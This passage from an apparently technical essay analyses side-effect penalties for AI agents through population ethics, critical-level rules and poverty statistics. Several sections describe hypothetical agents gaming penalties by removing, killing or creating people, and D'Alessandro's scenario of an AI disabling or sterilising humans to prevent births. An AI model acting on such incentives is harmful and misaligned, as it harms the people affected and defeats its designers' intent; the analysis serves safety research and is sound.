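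| Rule | Family alone | With Euclid at 4 | With Euclid at −14 | With Euclid and a twin, both at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | one child | one child | two children | one child |
| Number-sensitive, with the levels above | two children | two children | two children | one child |
| Restricted critical-level, $c = 2$ | one child | one child | two children | one child |
| Critical-level, $c = 2$ | one child | one child | one child | one child |
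| Total | two children | two children | two children | two children |

An AI agent is in a similar position to the parent, except that most of the strangers are alive. An agent in a care home does not know how many people live in the next town or how they are doing. If it ignores them, it can get the wrong answer by an average rule's own standard, but it still gets the right answer under a critical-level rule. Blackorby and colleagues make this point about human decision makers, who rarely have information about the long dead or people in the far future. They suspect that people will behave as if they accepted existence independence, whatever their principles.

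Blackorby and colleagues also find the condition attractive in itself. Suppose a group of people leaves Earth, settles on a distant planet and loses contact for good. When the colonists make a decision that affects only themselves, it would be odd if the right choice depended on how many people still live on Earth. Someone who cares about the total number of people who ever live could disagree, and they accept that such a person might settle for utility independence.

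The condition covers only people the agent does not affect, and an agent can affect people it does not observe. In the experiment with a shared code repository, the agents' edits broke the services of teams that took no part in the conversation. An agent with a critical-level rule still has to work out whom its action might affect.

### From independence to a critical level

*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, a survey by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), gives the formal result. A ranking that is complete and transitive and depends only on people's lifetime welfare meets the following five conditions if and only if it is critical-level generalized utilitarianism.

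- **Strong Pareto.** If the same people exist in two outcomes and all fare equally well in both, the outcomes are equally good. If nobody fares worse in one of them and somebody fares better, that one is better.
- **Continuity.** For a fixed population, a small change in welfare never makes the ranking jump. Formally, the set of welfare lists at least as good as a given list contains its boundary, and so does the set of lists that are no better.
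- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which person has which welfare level.
- **Existence of a critical level.** For at least one population there is a level $c$ such that adding a person at $c$, with everyone else unaffected, gives an equally good outcome.
- **Existence independence**, as defined above.

In their later paper, the same three economists assume that every population has a critical level. They need to assume this for only one population, because existence independence implies that the same level applies to all the others.

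The proof begins with populations of a fixed size of at least three. Continuity and strong Pareto guarantee a value function that rises with each person's welfare. Existence independence implies that whether a gain for Ben outweighs a loss for Ada cannot depend on Cy, and whether a gain for Cy outweighs a loss for Ben cannot depend on Ada. These pairs overlap, so a theorem of W. M. Gorman implies that the ranking must follow a sum with a separate term for each person. Anonymity lets every term use the same function, so the sum is $\sum_i g(w_i)$ for some continuous, increasing $g$. The same $g$ works for every population size because adding unaffected people must not change how the original group's outcomes rank.

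Next comes the single critical level. Suppose that adding someone at $c$ to a particular population $\bar u$ makes no difference, and take any other population $u$. With $\sim$ for "equally good",

$$(\bar u, c) \sim \bar u \;\Rightarrow\; (u, \bar u, c) \sim (u, \bar u) \;\Rightarrow\; (u, c) \sim u$$

The first arrow adds the people in $u$ to both sides, and the second removes the people in $\bar u$ from both. Existence independence allows both steps, so $c$ is also a critical level for $u$.

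Populations of different sizes are now easy to compare. Add imaginary people at $c$ to the smaller one until the sizes match, which leaves its value unchanged. If $u$ has $n$ people and $v$ has $m$, with $n$ the larger number, then $u$ is at least as good as $v$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(u_i) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} g(v_i) + (n-m)\,g(c)$$

Subtracting $n\,g(c)$ from both sides gives the critical-level formula. For very small populations, we add a few people at level $c$ to both sides so that the result for three or more people applies.

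The incentive to remove Cy when $c = 2$ therefore follows from the five conditions, and a designer who keeps all five can protect him only by choosing a lower $c$.

The theorem fixes neither $c$ nor the shape of $g$. To get the plain sum, Blackorby and colleagues add the condition that a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it. Dropping independence allows quite different rules. Spears and Stefánsson (2021) derive critical-level generalized utilitarianism by replacing one of Asheim and Zuber's axioms for rank-discounting with same-number independence.

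### Choosing under uncertainty

An agent seldom knows exactly what its actions will lead to. If it maximises expected reward, two value functions that rank certain outcomes identically can lead it to different choices. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, extend the theorem to this setting. They keep strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and a minimal assumption that some critical level exists, and they add that society maximises an expected value. Existence independence for certain outcomes then yields only

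$$\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\left(\sum_i \big(g(w_i) - g(c)\big)\right)\right]$$

where $\varphi$ can be any continuous, increasing function with $\varphi(0) = 0$. It makes no difference to certain outcomes, but it matters for gambles. Suppose that each person contributes 3, and compare ten people for certain with an even chance of five or fifteen. Without $\varphi$, both options are worth 30. If $\varphi$ is a square root, the certain option is worth 5.48 and the gamble 5.29.

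Removing $\varphi$ requires two stronger conditions. Spears and Zuber first extend existence independence to gambles, so that the ranking of two options doesn't change when both gain a person whose existence and welfare are certain. This excludes the square root but still allows rules that multiply. Suppose each person at some welfare level doubles an outcome's value. Two people for certain are then worth 4, and an even chance of one or three people is worth $(2+8)/2 = 5$. Adding one more person who is certain to exist doubles these values to 8 and 10, so the gamble still ranks higher.

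The other condition is risk neutrality about population size. When everyone who might live would have the same welfare, ten billion people for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of five or fifteen billion. That excludes the multiplying rule too, and what remains is expected critical-level generalized utilitarianism:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \big(g(w_i) - g(c)\big)\right]$$

Unlike the theorem for certain outcomes, this version also settles how large one difference in value is compared with another, because an expected-value ranking determines its value function up to a choice of zero and unit. The designer then only has to choose how heavily to weigh the whole penalty against the task reward.

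A safety-minded designer may well object to risk neutrality about population size. Under this condition, an even chance of losing ten billion people out of fifteen is no worse than losing five billion for certain. Spears and Zuber mention an earlier principle, preference for catastrophe avoidance, which implies that the gamble is worse. But they also point out that total and average utilitarianism both satisfy the condition, as does one prominent egalitarian rule. A designer who wants extra caution about disasters could keep $\varphi$ and make it concave, but the agent's choices among gambles would then depend on unaffected people again.

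Spears and Zuber also derive a rule in this family without assuming existence independence. They use a principle called "no leveling down for probabilistic lives", which applies when a policy can shift some probability of existing between two possible people, one of whom would have a better life. Under this principle, it is better if the better life gets the larger chance. Together with their basic conditions, the principle implies the expected critical-level rule.

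### Strangers in large numbers

As Tarsney and Thomas proved, a designer who prefers averages ends up with a critical-level ranking anyway when most people are unaffected. A little algebra shows why. Let $X$ be the affected group, with critical-level value $V_c(X)$, and $Z$ a background population with average welfare $c$. The average over both groups is

$$c + \frac{V_c(X)}{|X| + |Z|}$$

If $Z$ is far larger than both $X$ and another possible group $Y$, the two denominators are almost equal, so the group with the higher critical-level value also has the higher average.

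The average rule's choice between two options can depend on how many people neither option affects. Suppose one option raises ten billion people from 1 to 2 and the other adds 100 billion newcomers at 1.5. With no one else in the population, the average rule prefers raising the existing people. With another 20 billion people at an average of 1, it prefers adding the newcomers, because that gives an average of 1.38 rather than 1.33. The two options tie when this background population is 15 billion. A critical-level rule with a critical level of 1 values the newcomers at 50 billion and the improvement at 10 billion, whatever the size of the background population.

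The size of the background population the theorem needs depends on the groups compared, so no single size works for every choice. The theorem also doesn't cover ties. If Di's welfare is exactly $c$, the critical-level rule is neutral about adding her, but the average still falls slightly whenever the people already affected are better off than the background. And the two rules agree only on rankings, so a designer would still have to multiply the penalty's weight by the total number of people to keep the incentive equally strong.

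Even with these limits, the result weakens the case for an average, because an average makes the critical level depend on whom the designer counts. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that agents with non-additive rules may be open to manipulation. Someone could conceivably change an AI's choices by editing a register of people whom those choices don't affect. Setting $c$ directly, rather than as an average, avoids that particular problem.

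### Counts and rates

Economists who measure poverty face a similar choice. Their most common measure is the headcount ratio, the share of the population with incomes below a poverty line. The International Poverty Centre's *Headcount Poverty Comparisons* (2005) contrasts it with the aggregate headcount, the number of poor people, which economists use far less.

The ratio satisfies replication invariance, so measured poverty stays the same if a country merges with an exact copy of itself. *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons* (Hassoun and Subramanian, 2012) shows that this condition, despite its reputation for being innocuous, is incompatible with other plausible axioms, in particular the idea that a measure of poverty should ignore people who are not poor.

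A two-person case shows the clash between ignoring the non-poor and replication invariance. Suppose Ben is poor and Ada is not. If the non-poor don't count, measured poverty is the same as it would be with Ben alone. By replication invariance, it is also the same as it would be with two people as poor as Ben. So measured poverty does not change if Ada becomes as poor as Ben. A measure that rises in that case must violate one of the two conditions. The headcount ratio violates the first, since it falls when rich people move in, and the aggregate headcount violates replication invariance.

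Unharmed people in a side-effect penalty correspond to the non-poor in a poverty measure, so an average loss is like a poverty rate and a sum of losses is like a count of the poor. Critical-level rules fit this comparison less closely, because adding a well-off person raises a critical-level value but doesn't change the number of poor people. A penalty that records only losses is therefore more like a poverty measure than a welfare measure.

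### The egalitarian objection

Egalitarians care about how people fare compared with one another, so the welfare of unaffected people can matter a great deal to them. If Ada, with a welfare of 8, joins a town, she creates no inequality if everyone there has 8, but she does if everyone has 2. An agent that follows existence independence ignores this difference.

The disagreement is sharper when outcomes are uncertain. Economists credit Roger Myerson with an example in which two people each have an even chance of a welfare of 1 or 0. Under one policy, both get 1 or both get 0. Under the other, exactly one of them gets 1. Each person's chances are the same under both policies, and a critical-level rule ranks the policies equally. Many egalitarians prefer the first policy because neither person ends up worse off than the other. Spears and Zuber describe a rule that also ranks the first policy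 higher. They show that adding a person who is certain to exist, and whose welfare is the same whichever gamble is chosen, can reverse that rule's ranking of two other gambles. The reversal requires a suitable degree of inequality aversion, but an egalitarian can defend it because the added person gives the others one more person to be better or worse off than.

Making $g$ concave answers only part of this, because the rule still attaches no value to equality itself and remains indifferent in Myerson's example.

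Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, reply more directly by showing that a ranking that rejects independence must violate one of two principles. The first is that a plan with a better result in every case is better. The second is that plans which give every person the same chances are equally good. Suppose that a ranking puts outcome $u$ above outcome $v$ for Ada and Ben when Cy's welfare is 1, but $v$ above $u$ when it is 8. A fair coin decides whether Cy gets 1 or 8. One plan gives Ada and Ben $u$ if Cy gets 1 and $v$ if he gets 8, and a second plan does the reverse. The first plan gives the better result however the coin lands, so it is better by the first principle. But under both plans, Ada and Ben each have an even chance of their welfare in $u$ or in $v$, and Cy has an even chance of 1 or 8, so the plans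 are equally good by the second principle.

An egalitarian will reject the second principle because of Myerson's example. For populations that can vary, Gustafsson and colleagues therefore use a weaker principle that does not settle his example. It applies only when everyone affected is certain to exist, and it compares those people's prospects. In their illustration, Bob is certain to exist, but Ann exists only if a coin lands heads, in which case her welfare is 1.

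| | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Bob, tails | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Option B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Option B gives Bob an even chance of 9 or 1 rather than 7 or 1, and it makes no difference to Ann. The average rule still chooses A, and so does a rule that maximises the expected welfare of the worst-off person. Every expected critical-level rule chooses B. Option A avoids the gap between Ann and Bob, so an egalitarian can insist that it is better, but it lowers Bob's expected welfare without benefiting Ann.

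The weaker principle does not settle Myerson's example by itself. But it leads to the same additive family when combined with the other conditions Gustafsson and colleagues adopt, and that family is indifferent in the example. Egalitarians who want to keep their preference for shared luck therefore have to give up one of those conditions.

The case for existence independence in a side-effect penalty depends on the setting. In a city, an agent with an egalitarian rule would need to know how everyone fares, including people it will never affect. Tarsney and Thomas also find that, when the background population is large, various egalitarian rules converge to a rule that adds up concavely transformed welfare, so the choice between them might seldom matter in practice. In a care home, the agent can see all the residents, so the argument from missing information is much weaker. If the home's managers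 care about equality among the residents for its own sake, they have a good reason to reject existence independence there.

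## What happens when the rule is applied to losses instead of welfare?

A critical-level rule ranks whole outcomes by everyone's welfare, whereas a side-effect penalty adds up losses from a baseline. To combine them, a designer has to decide where the critical level enters the formula. The penalty could be the fall in critical-level value from the baseline, a sum of losses with a fixed "critical loss" subtracted from each, or a sum of losses in which anyone who is absent is assigned the critical level as their welfare. The derivations below are original and use the same people as before, with Ada at 8, Ben at 5 and Cy at 1, on a scale from −5 to 10.

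### Penalizing a fall in critical-level value

Let $B$ be the set of people in the baseline and $O$ the set of people in the actual outcome. The penalty is the difference between the two critical-level values:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i \in B}(b_i - c) \;-\; \sum_{i \in O}(w_i - c)$$

With $c = 2$, the shortcut that lowers Ben's welfare from 5 to 2 has a penalty of 3, the same as under a plain sum of losses. The agent can cancel that penalty by creating Di at a welfare of 5, as it can under the critical-level rule itself.

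This penalty can also become negative, which rewards the AI for creating people above the critical level. The obvious fix is to clip the total, counting anything below zero as zero. The table uses the earlier task rewards of 2 for the slow route and 4 for the shortcut, with a penalty weight of 1.

| What the agent does | Fall in value | Score without the clip | Score with the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
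| Slow route | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow route, adds Di at 5 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Shortcut, adds Di at 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The clip makes things worse for Ben. Without it, the agent creates Di but still takes the slow route, because harming Ben would add a loss of 3 for a gain of only 2. With it, creating Di has value to the agent only if it offsets a harm, so the agent creates her and takes the shortcut that harms Ben.

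Alamdari and colleagues' no-credit reward caps each value function separately, so one person's gain cannot offset another's loss unless a single function combines them. A stepwise baseline also helps a little. If the designer clips the penalty at every step, a newcomer who arrives after the harm cannot offset it, and the agent escapes the penalty only when a single action both harms Ben and brings in Di.

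### Subtracting a critical loss

Another option is to treat the losses themselves as the numbers that the rule adds up. Write $\ell_i$ for person $i$'s loss and $k$ for a critical loss, the loss at which adding a person to the count changes nothing:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i (\ell_i - k)$$

For a fixed group, the penalty is the plain sum of losses minus a constant. But if the agent can affect who is counted, then for any positive $k$ it can lower the penalty by adding people whose losses are smaller than $k$. Suppose $k = 1$ and the agent has caused Ben a loss of 3. It then adds six neighbours to the count and causes each a loss of 0.5. The total loss rises from 3 to 6, but the penalty falls by 3. Adding three neighbours whom it does not harm at all would lower the penalty by the same amount.

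A designer might try to prevent this by summing only over people who have suffered a loss, but that gives the agent a reason to do harm. Ada is left out of the sum while she is unharmed, but if the agent lowers her welfare from 8 to 7.5, she enters it with −0.5.

A positive $k$ reduces the gain from dropping people whom the agent has harmed. With $k = 1$, dropping Ben lowers the penalty by 2 rather than 3. But to remove the gain for every possible harm, $k$ would have to be 15, the largest loss the scale allows, and each unharmed newcomer would then lower the penalty by 15. With a negative $k$, the agent would gain even by dropping people who have lost nothing.

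This leaves $k = 0$, which is the plain sum. The critical level is easy to set for losses because an unharmed person should make no difference to a measure of harm. It is harder to set for welfare, where we must decide how good a life has to be before adding it makes an outcome better. For losses, the hard question is how large a loss to assign to somebody who exists in only one of the two outcomes.

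### Assigning a welfare level to absent people

An absence level $a$ answers it by giving each person a welfare number in the outcome where that person does not exist. Write $\tilde b_i$ and $\tilde w_i$ for person $i$'s welfare in the baseline and in the actual outcome, with $a$ filled in wherever the person is absent. The penalty is then

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i \in B \cup O} \max\big(0,\; \tilde b_i - \tilde w_i\big)$$

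Someone who moves to another care home still exists, so this formula still counts his actual welfare, and the agent cannot avoid the penalty by transferring him.

When $a = c$, filling in $c$ for absent people leaves critical-level value unchanged, because a person at $c$ contributes nothing to it. The fall in that value is therefore $\sum (\tilde b_i - \tilde w_i)$. This penalty differs only in applying the clip to each person instead of the total, so Di's welfare can no longer offset Ben's loss.

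Setting the level at 2 gives mixed results. The agent's penalty is 8 for reducing Ada's welfare to 0, but only 6 for removing her. Removing Cy carries no penalty because his welfare of 1 is below the level. Adding Di carries a penalty of 1 if her welfare is 1 and none if it is 3.

The general condition follows from comparing the two costs. Harming someone from $b$ down to $w$ costs $b - w$, and removing that person costs $\max(0, b - a)$. If $b$ is above $a$, removal is cheaper exactly when $b - a < b - w$, which means $w < a$. If $b$ is at or below $a$, removal is free and every harm costs more, and $w$ is again below $a$. So for any harm,

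$$\text{removal is cheaper than harm} \iff w < a$$

An agent that has already done such a harm reduces its penalty by $\min(a, b) - w$ if it also removes the person. For example, if it has lowered Ben to −5, removing him reduces the penalty by 7. Under the plain sum that dropped him from the count, the reduction would have been 10, so the absence level shrinks the incentive to remove him by less than a third.

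This penalty keeps the main attraction of the critical-level rule, since people the agent does not affect add nothing to the sum. But it violates anonymity and strong Pareto, two of the conditions from which Blackorby and colleagues derived the rule. If Ada and Ben swap welfare levels, the penalty is 3 even though the same levels occur as before. If everyone gains, the penalty stays at zero. Their theorem therefore does not justify using a critical level this way, and the designer has to judge the absence level by the incentives it creates.

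### Absence levels in poverty statistics

Economists who measure poverty have had to choose a similar number for people who die. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, observed that all the commonly used measures show poverty falling when a poor person dies. They propose counting those who died early until they would have reached a normal lifespan of about 80 years, and assigning them an income.

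Suppose one poor person and one rich person are alive at any time. The poor live for 40 years and the rich for 80, and a new person replaces each one who dies. The poverty rate among the living is 1/2. The adjusted rate, which also includes the poor person who died early, is 2/3.

The income assigned to people who die early largely determines the result. *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) proves this for the poverty rate in a population where nobody's income changes with age. If the poor who die early are assigned an income below the poverty line, the rate is the same in old age as in youth, but if the assigned income is above the line, their deaths still make poverty appear to fall.

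Lefebvre and colleagues propose assigning everyone who dies early the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. Among Belgians aged 60 or over, the official poverty rate was 20.8%. Adding people who had died early at their former incomes raised poverty rates by about one percentage point, while adding them at the indifference income raised the rates by six or seven points.

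Their proposal roughly corresponds to an absence level of 0 on the welfare scale used here. An agent that has lowered Ada to −5 could therefore reduce its penalty by 5 by killing her. This makes some sense in a statistic, because death would not leave her worse off than such a life. But a penalty has to guide the agent that caused her misery, and it should not reward that agent for also ending her life.

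*Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) uses a stricter rule, which counts each year that someone loses to an early death as at least as bad as a year in poverty. This matters in a case like Botswana, where extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5% of the population between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6. The equivalent requirement for a side-effect penalty is that it should never be smaller for removing a person than for harming them.

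They also warn against combining two separate rates. In their example, a society has two newborns who are not poor and two one-year-olds. The index averages the share of living people who are poor and the share of all four people who have died early.

| The two one-year-olds | Poor, as a share of the living | Dead, as a share of everyone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
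| One poor, one dead | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Both dead | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first death raises the index and the second lowers it, although a poor child dies in both cases. The two rates have different denominators, so the effect of a death depends on how many people are still alive. A penalty that combined the average loss among the people present with a term for the share removed would have the same problem. Summing losses over everyone who exists in either outcome avoids it.

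### Absence levels that nobody chose

In reinforcement learning, an agent can have an absence level that nobody chose. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the chance that it dies. They prove that such an agent behaves as though death were a state with a reward of 0 forever, although nobody specified that value.

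The consequences depend on where the reward scale begins. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but seeks death if the same rewards are shifted to lie between −1 and 0. Ordinarily, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what such an agent does.

The same default appears in working software. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments, has two tasks for detecting algorithms that wrongly treat the end of an episode as worth zero. The agent can move between two states until time runs out, or it can end the episode early. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards stopping early does badly in the first and well in the second. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes fixing this by learning an explicit reward for the state that follows the end of an episode.

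A side-effect penalty can have the same problem. Suppose a designer leaves the welfare of absent people at zero, the software's default, and adds 5 to the welfare of everyone who exists so that no number is negative. Losses for people who exist in both outcomes stay the same, but the penalty for removing Ben rises from 5 to 10. If the designer instead subtracts 10, so that nobody's welfare is above zero, removing anyone adds no penalty.

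The Craft-World rewards of Alamdari and colleagues were all negative, so they are on a scale of this kind. If a designer treated a removed agent as having reached a terminal state, where it can gain no further reward, its value would be 0, which is more than the second agent ever earned.

### Why no single level works

The designer can ensure that removing someone is never penalized less than harming them by setting the absence level at −5, the bottom of the scale, so that nobody can fall below it. Removing Ada then adds 13 to the penalty, the same as reducing her to the worst possible life, and removing Cy adds 6. But adding Di at −4 now carries no penalty, because her life, though terrible, is still above the absence level.

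| What the agent does | Level −5 | Level 0 | Level 2 | −5 for removals, 2 for additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms Ada down to 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Harms Ada down to −5 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Removes Ada | 13 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Removes Cy | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Adds Di at −4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Adds Di at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds Di at 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let $m$ be the lowest possible welfare. If removing a person is never to be penalized less than harming them, $a$ must be at most $m$. If creating any life that is bad for the person who lives it is to be penalized, $a$ must be at least 0. Both conditions can hold only if $m$ is at least 0, meaning that nobody can have a life that is bad for them. A compromise such as $a = -2$ leaves a smaller version of each gap. The agent can still reduce its penalty by removing people it has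 harmed to below −2, and it can still create lives between −2 and 0 without penalty.

### Separate levels for removals and additions

The last column of the table uses one absence level $r$ for people who exist only in the baseline and another level $s$ for people who exist only in the outcome:

$$\sum_{i \in B \cap O} \max(0,\, b_i - w_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \in B \setminus O} (b_i - r) \;+\; \sum_{i \in O \setminus B} \max(0,\, s - w_i)$$

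With $r = -5$ and $s = 2$, the penalty for removing a person is never smaller than the penalty for harming them, and adding anyone with welfare below 2 is penalized. An agent that has reduced Ada to −5, the bottom of the scale, still gets the same penalty of 13 whether or not it also removes her. Lowering $r$ to −6 breaks this tie. The rule requires welfare to have a lower limit, because otherwise some harm would be penalized more than removal however low the designer set $r$.

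More troublingly, the penalty is larger for removing well-off people than for removing badly-off ones. An agent that must lose either Ada or Cy will choose to lose Cy, because the penalty is 6 for Cy and 13 for Ada. A flat penalty of 15 for every removal would treat them equally and still be at least as large as the penalty for any harm.

The penalty under the two-level rule also doesn't follow a single ordering of outcomes. Suppose Di would have a welfare of 0. If she exists in the baseline, removing her adds a penalty of 5 and leaving her alone adds none, so the outcome with her ranks higher. If she does not exist in the baseline, adding her brings a penalty of 2, so the same two outcomes rank the other way round. No single welfare number for her absence can reproduce both rankings, because it would have to be below 0 in the first case and above 0 in the second.

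The same reversal occurs for anyone with a welfare between −5 and 2. For these people the rule favours whatever would have happened by default, so the choice of baseline matters even more than in an ordinary penalty. With a stepwise baseline, an agent that adds Di at 0 and removes her one step later incurs a penalty of 2 and then one of 5, although the population ends up as it began. With a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the final penalty is 0, so the agent can cancel the penalty for creating Di by killing her, unless people are still counted after they die.

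This dependence on the default would be a serious defect in an ethical theory of which population is best. But a side-effect penalty is only meant to discourage the agent from changing things it was not asked to change. Under the two-level rule, the agent gets no bonus for adding anyone and is penalized for every removal, which seems worth the loss of a consistent ordering. The main worry is that the agent might become too reluctant to let new people come into existence.

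### Could the penalty make an agent oppose births?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI with a strong aversion to causing harm could conclude that people should not have children. He is criticizing moderate deontology, the view that reasons against harming are much, but not infinitely, stronger than reasons for benefiting. Many of its supporters also accept the procreation asymmetry, according to which there are strong reasons against creating bad lives but weak or no reasons for creating good ones.

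The argument builds on the philosopher David Benatar's case against procreation. Benatar holds that most lives are very bad, but D'Alessandro points out that moderate deontology needs a much weaker premise. Creating a person causes all the pains and pleasures in that person's life. If causing pain is harming and causing pleasure is benefiting, procreation is wrong unless the pleasures outweigh the pains by a wide margin. For example, a life with 12 units of good and 7 of bad has a balance of 5, which makes it as good as Ben's. But if harms count double, the bad comes to 14, which exceeds the 12 units of good, so the life should not begin.

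A penalty based on lifetime welfare avoids this step because it weighs the good and bad in a life equally. With such a life, Di would have a welfare of 5, and adding her would incur no penalty. But the asymmetry returns when the agent does not know how her life will go. Suppose she has a 95% chance of a welfare of 6 and a 5% chance of −4. Under the two-level rule, the good outcome doesn't reduce the penalty and the bad one adds 6, so the expected penalty is 0.3. An agent that helps a fertility clinic bring about 1,000 such births faces an expected penalty of 300. Since almost every newborn has some chance of a bad life, the agent would face an expected penalty for almost every life it added.

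The designer could instead compare the addition level with a newcomer's expected welfare. Di's is 5.5, which is above 2, so adding Di would incur no penalty. The drawback is that adding someone with an even chance of 10 or −5 would also incur no penalty, because their expected welfare is 2.5. Lowering the addition level to 0 would help less. It would remove the penalty for every life that is certain to be worth living, but Di would still incur an expected penalty of 0.2, because the likely good outcome doesn't offset the possible bad one.

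More alarmingly, D'Alessandro claims that such an AI might act against people who already exist. Many deontologists hold that each agent must avoid doing wrong itself, not minimise everyone's wrongdoing. An AI with that view would probably not kill people to stop them from having children. But it might expect humans to use it to create vast numbers of people, for instance by colonising the galaxy. If it wants to minimise its own future wrongs, it might prefer disabling about $10^{10}$ people now to helping create $10^{23}$ or more later. It might also consider mass sterilisation permissible, or persuade a small group of leaders that births should stop.

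Whether a penalty leads to similar behaviour depends on how it treats births that would have happened anyway. With a single absence level at the top of the scale, 10, it would, because preventing a birth adds no penalty and adding a person almost always does. Under the two-level rule, the penalty for preventing a birth in the baseline is at least as large as for the worst harm to that person, or 11 for somebody who would have had a welfare of 6. The penalty is the same whether the agent prevents the birth by force or by persuasion, provided its forecasts reach far enough to include the effect.

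D'Alessandro's galaxy case is harder to make here because the baseline excludes births that would happen only with the AI's help. An agent that can refuse to help incurs no penalty and has no reason to hurt anyone. D'Alessandro replies that people would probably replace an AI that refused. But if the replacement would create the new lives, those lives are part of the baseline, and the agent would incur a large penalty for preventing them.

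The danger remains if the agent expects to carry out the work itself, for example because its operators will modify it to comply. At 0.3 per birth, the penalty for $10^{23}$ births would be $3 \times 10^{22}$, while the penalty for the worst possible harm to every living person would be at most about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$. This is a strong reason to base the penalty on expected welfare, which reduces the penalty for such births to zero.

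D'Alessandro considers two other remedies and doubts both. The first is to give harms only twice the weight of benefits. This might make procreation permissible, but the closer the weights are to equal, the more the view resembles the consequentialism it was meant to replace. That resemblance need not matter to someone designing a penalty. The second remedy is to add absolute safety rules. Nearly every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a strict ban would leave the AI unable to act. A ban only on risks above a threshold gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. A penalty with a finite weight avoids this particular problem, because it still ranks a thousand deaths as better than extinction when both are unacceptable.

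### Actions that change who is born

D'Alessandro discusses a related argument that is more damaging to a penalty that tracks individuals. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill pointed out that ordinary actions shift the timing of conceptions, so different children are born. Someone who holds up traffic for a minute may therefore help cause every harm in the lives of people who would not otherwise have existed. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, the safest course is to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill use this conclusion to challenge the deontological views that lead to it, and do not endorse it themselves.

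The two-level rule leads to this paralysis. Suppose a delay replaces one future child with another, and both would have a welfare of 6. The rule counts the child in the baseline as removed, for a penalty of 11, and adds no penalty for the other child. An agent whose actions affect millions of later conceptions would face a total penalty so large that it could hardly do anything. Most people would say that nothing bad has happened in the replacement, but even a single absence level of 2 gives a penalty of 4. Only the penalty on the fall in critical-level value is zero, because it does not depend on which child is born.

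D'Alessandro endorses a reply by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who argues that when an action does not increase anyone's risk of harm as judged in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A penalty can do something similar by comparing each possible person's prospects under the action and under the baseline. The agent cannot tell which children a traffic delay will bring about or prevent. As far as it knows, each possible child has the same chance of being born and the same expected welfare either way, so there is no loss to penalize.

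This method still protects future people whose identities are unknown. Suppose the agent buries waste that will lower the welfare of 100 later residents from 6 to 4 each. Each possible resident's expected welfare falls by 2 times that person's chance of existing. Because there will be 100 residents, these chances add up to 100, so the penalty is 200.

Comparing prospects is riskier when people already exist. A gamble that changes Ben's welfare from 5 to either 10 or 0, with equal chances, leaves his expected welfare at 5, so the agent could take it without penalty. A designer could therefore penalize the losses that existing people actually suffer, and compare prospects only for people not yet conceived.

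## Should welfare be counted over whole lives or at each time step?

The welfare levels of Ada, Ben and Cy have so far been totals for whole lives, but a reinforcement-learning agent collects its reward one step at a time. A designer might therefore apply a population rule at each step to whoever is alive then. Blackorby and colleagues warn against this, because the single-period version of a rule can contradict the whole-life version and can favour killing people whose lives are worth living. In their example, average utilitarianism applied to a single period favours painlessly killing anyone whose welfare is below the average, as long as the death affects nobody else.

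An original calculation shows that the same act can raise the average at each time step and lower the average over whole lives. Suppose the three people each live for ten periods, with constant welfare per period of 0.8 for Ada, 0.5 for Ben and 0.1 for Cy. The average among the living is 0.47. If the agent kills Cy after five periods, that average rises to 0.65 for the remaining five. The whole-life average still counts Cy, whose lifetime welfare drops from 1 to 0.5, so it falls from 4.67 to 4.5.

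The same thing happens with a critical level. Write $w_{it}$ for person $i$'s welfare in period $t$, $W_i$ for lifetime welfare, $L_i$ for the number of periods the person lives and $c'$ for a critical level that the designer applies in every period. Then

$$\sum_t \; \sum_{i \text{ alive at } t} (w_{it} - c') = \sum_i \big(W_i - c' L_i\big)$$

The per-period rule subtracts $c'$ for each period a person lives, so the agent gains by killing anyone whose welfare per period is below $c'$. If the designer spreads a critical level of 2 evenly over ten periods, $c'$ is 0.2, and Cy's welfare per period is below that. The lifetime rule subtracts 2 once, however long he lives. Cy then contributes −1 if he lives out his life and −1.5 if he dies halfway through, so the agent loses by killing him but still gains by preventing his birth.

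Blackorby and colleagues write that when welfare is counted over whole lives, killing someone shortens a life but does not change the size of the population. They also hold that a person can gain by surviving a dangerous illness but not by coming into existence, since someone who never exists has no interests. That is a reason to treat a death as a loss to the person who dies rather than as a drop in the number of people counted.

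### People who are already dead

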